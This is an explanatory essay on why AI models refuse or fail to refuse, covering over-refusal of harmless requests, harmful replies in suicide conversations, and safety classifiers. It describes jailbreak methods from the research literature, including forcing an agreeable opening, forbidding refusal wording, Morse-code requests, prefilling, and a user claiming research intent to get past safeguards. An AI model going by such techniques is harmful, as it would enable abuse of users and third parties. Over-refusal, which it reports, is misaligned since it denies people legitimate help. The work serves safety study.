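The developer can also use information from outside the message. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send the same message and get different answers. Most users are unaffected, but someone flagged by mistake gets a less helpful model, perhaps without knowing why.

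Questions about suicide are often ambiguous too. PsyPost describes a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which chatbots' responses matched experts' assessments for questions with very low or very high risk. For questions with intermediate risk, responses varied considerably, and the chatbots differed from one another.

### Where the line is one of degree

A user who asks for a gory scene is usually open about wanting a description of violence. The difficulty for the model is deciding how much is too much, because a war novel, a report on a massacre and a piece of gratuitous gore may all describe the same injuries.

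Content is harder to block when it lies close to the limit of what a policy allows. Suppose a policy forbids anything above 6 on a ten-point scale of goriness, and a grader's ratings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The grader would wrongly pass a passage with a true value of 9 about one time in 700, but one at 6.5 about 31% of the time. If most gory passages lie near the limit and most weapons instructions lie far beyond theirs, the grader will make many more mistakes about gore. The model has the same difficulty when it judges content itself, which may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on gore than on any other category. Clearer standards would reduce the variation, but some passages would still lie near the limit. Reasonable people also disagree about where to set the limit for hateful content.

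People can have a legitimate need for harmful content in fiction or research, but they can also invent one to get past safeguards. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn. While having suicidal thoughts, he got round a chatbot's safeguards by telling it that he was a student doing research and was not suicidal. A model that accepts every such claim will give harmful help to people in danger, but rejecting them all will fail novelists and students.

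Anthropic addresses part of this problem with a classifier on claude.ai that looks for suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the site displays a banner with ways to reach human support. An unnecessary banner does very little harm to a novelist, so the classifier can flag such fiction as a possible warning sign.

### Intent that takes several messages to show

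OpenAI observes in its statement on violence that a message may seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and four kinds of remark, such as praise for a past attacker or a question about when a building is busiest, are each ten times as common among those users as among everyone else. The chance that a user who makes one of these remarks is planning an attack is about 1 in 1,000. For a user who makes all four, it is about 1 in 2, if the remarks are independent of one another within each group.

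| Remarks made so far | Chance that the user is planning an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One | 0.1% |
| Two | 1% |
| Three | 9% |
| Four | 50% |

A classifier that reads each message separately never gets above 0.1%. This is the reason to give a model summaries of earlier conversations, as OpenAI now does. But the table assumes that the remarks are independent, and often they aren't. A hunter may ask four questions about rifles for one innocent reason, and a system that counted each question as separate evidence would greatly overestimate the chance that the hunter meant harm.

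Evidence can also go out of date. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a suicidal person can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation. A warning sign from last month may be little help in judging someone's state today.

A model also tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which makes a bad reply harder to recover from. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Newer models took over partway through and read the older model's replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 91% of these conversations well, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The gap suggests that training can make a model better at changing course.

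### Competing goals and unfamiliar forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, and researchers still use both. One is that developers train a model towards goals that can conflict, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can exploit this by telling the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. That instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the agreeable opening, it is unlikely to go on to refuse. An attacker can also forbid the model to use the usual wording of a refusal.

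Conflicting goals also help explain failures that don't involve deliberate jailbreaks. When a system prompt tells a model to play an offensive character, a hateful answer plays the role well. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 similarly gave too much weight to system prompts.

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text, but it learns when to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training did not cover, as with the Morse code requests that got past GPT-4. A language with few safety examples could cause the same problem.

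*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) discusses attacks that combine several techniques, which may succeed even when the model can resist each technique separately. Twenty known techniques can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so a developer that trains a model against each technique alone leaves most combinations untried.

Both explanations are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them after the fact, which makes them more useful for designing tests than for predicting which attack will work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. GPT-6 Astra resisted an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, which shows that resistance can extend to some unfamiliar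 attacks.

### Training that mainly changes the first words

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. Researchers call this shallow alignment, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) both start from this finding.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the cause. Training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. Suppose that before safety training, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%. The error is 98 percentage points, so training changes that prediction a lot. But once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict how it will continue. If it gives each later word a probability of 97%, the error is only three points and training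 changes little. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that this imbalance persists through further training and that predictions late in an answer stay close to what they were before safety training.

A model trained this way can be good at refusing requests but poor at stopping partway through a harmful answer. If an attacker gets a harmful answer started, for instance by prefilling its opening words, the model may continue much as it would have without safety training. A model with a 1% chance of stopping after each sentence would finish 82% of 20-sentence harmful answers, while one with a 20% chance would finish only about 1%.

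Several research teams have tried to extend the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* presents training examples in a planned order, then measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer has become:

suppression = log(probability before safety training) − log(probability after)

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the new method. If these are natural logarithms, ordinary training made a typical token about 27 times less likely, and the new method made it about 8,100 times less likely. The model trained with the new method also resisted prefilling better. Ordinary training still had some effect deep in the answer, so it was only relatively shallow.

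*ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. Most of the effect of training then appears around the decision instead of the reply's opening words. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, so an attacker who could write the decision could still make the reply less safe. However, training had also made the reply itself harder to corrupt.

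*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of danger grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, but had little effect on the next words. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. This brought the signals into use, and models refused more strongly than when a check covered only the user's prompt.

Shallow training, which mainly affects the first few words of a reply, may be a particular problem in conversations about distress. A refusal to help with a bomb differs from a helpful answer in its first few words, but good and bad replies to someone who self-harms may both begin with sympathy, and the harmful remark may come three paragraphs later. GPT-4-early and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave replies that mixed support with something harmful.

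### Rare harm and false alarms

Classifiers outside the model avoid some of these problems but have to find a few harmful messages among many harmless ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Although it classifies 99% of all messages correctly, only about 9% of the messages it flags are harmful.

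The rarer the harm, the worse this becomes:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Correct flags in 100,000 messages | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |

In OpenAI's 2022 sample, only about one prompt in 6,000 included hateful content with threats, so the lower rows are the realistic ones. When one message in 1,000 is harmful, 90% of flags can be correct only if the classifier wrongly flags no more than about one harmless message in 9,000.

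Rechecking the 1,098 flagged messages with a second classifier can reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 98 of the harmful messages and only ten of the harmless ones. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same messages, so the gain is smaller.

The 999 false alarms in this example amount to about ten for every correct flag, so blocking every flagged message is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding ten wrongful refusals. For biological weapons it plainly does, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people, while a student with an innocent question about viruses can consult a textbook or, on Claude Fable 5, get an answer from a less capable model. Few users ask such questions anyway.

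Talk of sadness is hard to block safely because it is very common, most of it involves no danger, and a refusal can hurt someone who is already unhappy. Even when a classifier correctly flags someone as suicidal, that doesn't justify blocking the conversation, because a suicidal person needs a reply at least as much as a sad one does. A classifier for distress is useful when it triggers a response that does little harm if the classifier is wrong, such as a helpline banner or a more careful answer.

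Developers' results fit this reasoning. Anthropic's late-2025 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, while GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2% of harmless requests about biology. The tests differ too much for the ratio between these rates to be meaningful, but the rate is higher for biology, as expected.

Stronger measures, such as calling the police, require much more accurate predictions of suicide than anyone can make. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a system that identified high-risk people perfectly could not predict which of them would die. Some people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being taken to hospital against their will, and false alarms may discourage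 honesty further.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also mistake some harmless requests for harmful ones. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty and gets a refusal because of the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

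Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming language, such as those in OR-Bench and XSTest, two widely used sets from 2024. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tests many models for both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

Newer training methods have reduced this trade-off without removing it. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares three methods on reasoning models. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method, in which the model makes a safety decision before it starts reasoning, had the best balance, but it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

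*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have little understanding of why models reject harmless requests even when every label in their training data is correct. Part of the reason could be that prompts containing a given word are harmful more often in training than in ordinary use. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training prompts with the word "kill" are harmful, but only one in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use. A model that refused every prompt with the word would be right 90% of the time in training and wrong 99.9% of the time with real users.

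If that is the cause, more balanced examples should help. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage, before safety training, that teaches the model to tell similar-looking prompts apart. Other researchers leave the training unchanged and adjust the model's internal activity or word choice as it answers.

### Whether to end a dangerous conversation

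The sharpest disagreement about refusal concerns users who may be suicidal. Adam Raine's family want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened an earlier, firmer rule. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company's July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. Under guidance from May 2024, the model "should not change or quit the conversation", but it also must not encourage or enable self-harm.

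Strictly speaking, these rules are compatible, because a person can keep listening to someone while refusing to discuss methods, though Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, calls them contradictory. They are harder to follow than a rule to refuse, however, and the model has to follow them in every reply. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a user who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.999^1000). Ostrovsky reports that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, the month he died. Ending the conversation early avoids most of this accumulated risk.

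A long supportive conversation may also take the place of human help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in an exchange of nearly 1,800 pages, without telling her parents, best friend or therapist that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people. Nobody can know whether she would have told someone else if the chatbot had refused to talk.

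Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden refusal can itself do harm, because someone who has just disclosed something painful may experience it as rejection and become less willing to seek help again. They draw on counselling theory and users' accounts, including an anonymous social media post. They explain how this harm could happen but don't measure how often it does.

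*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about how models withdraw. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message introduced one of seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the order varied between clients. The participants then marked 829 replies for five things clinicians would expect in a good response.

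The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek some kind of support, but it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the user to keep talking in 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the latest message mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first exchange to 0.8% in the seventh. Over the same period, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

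A reply that doesn't invite the user to continue is not a refusal, and the user could have written again. Judd and colleagues tested one model, and they measured how well it followed clinical guidelines, not its effects on users. But they cite research that found that asking people about suicide does not give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce such thoughts. This weakens the case for treating the whole subject as too dangerous to discuss.

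Clinicians who want chatbots to keep talking to people at risk don't want them to discuss suicide methods. In Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside, a suicide-prevention clinician, said that chatbots must block information about methods "every time", because limiting access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention. Whiteside also wanted chatbots to create a sense of connection in the moment and then guide people towards human support. Both sides therefore want the model to refuse the dangerous request, but they disagree about whether it should keep talking to the person.

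Companies respond differently to users who may be at risk of self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when it classified a prompt as very likely to involve self-harm, while ChatGPT offered calming exercises along with crisis lines. The primer warns that cutting off a user in crisis may be harmful. It also cautions that a helpline number is not a safety plan, which is a written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

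*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

Ni and Yang propose a gradual alternative to a sudden refusal. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the user's feelings, describe in plain language the rule that prevents it from continuing, and offer a choice of next steps. It would also say that the limit was due to its design and not to anything the user had done. The ideas are sensible, but nobody had tested the full procedure when they proposed it. In some of the suggested wording, the chatbot also invites the user to come back and continue, which could encourage the emotional reliance that OpenAI tries to prevent.

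On the present evidence, a model should withhold methods and keep talking if it can do both reliably. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for long conversations show that this is hard. If a product does badly in such tests, or its developer has never run them, the case for ending the conversation when a user asks about methods is stronger, as long as the user is put directly in touch with a trained person. Clinicians call this direct introduction a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found it much more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but they knew of no AI company that offered one to users at risk of suicide.
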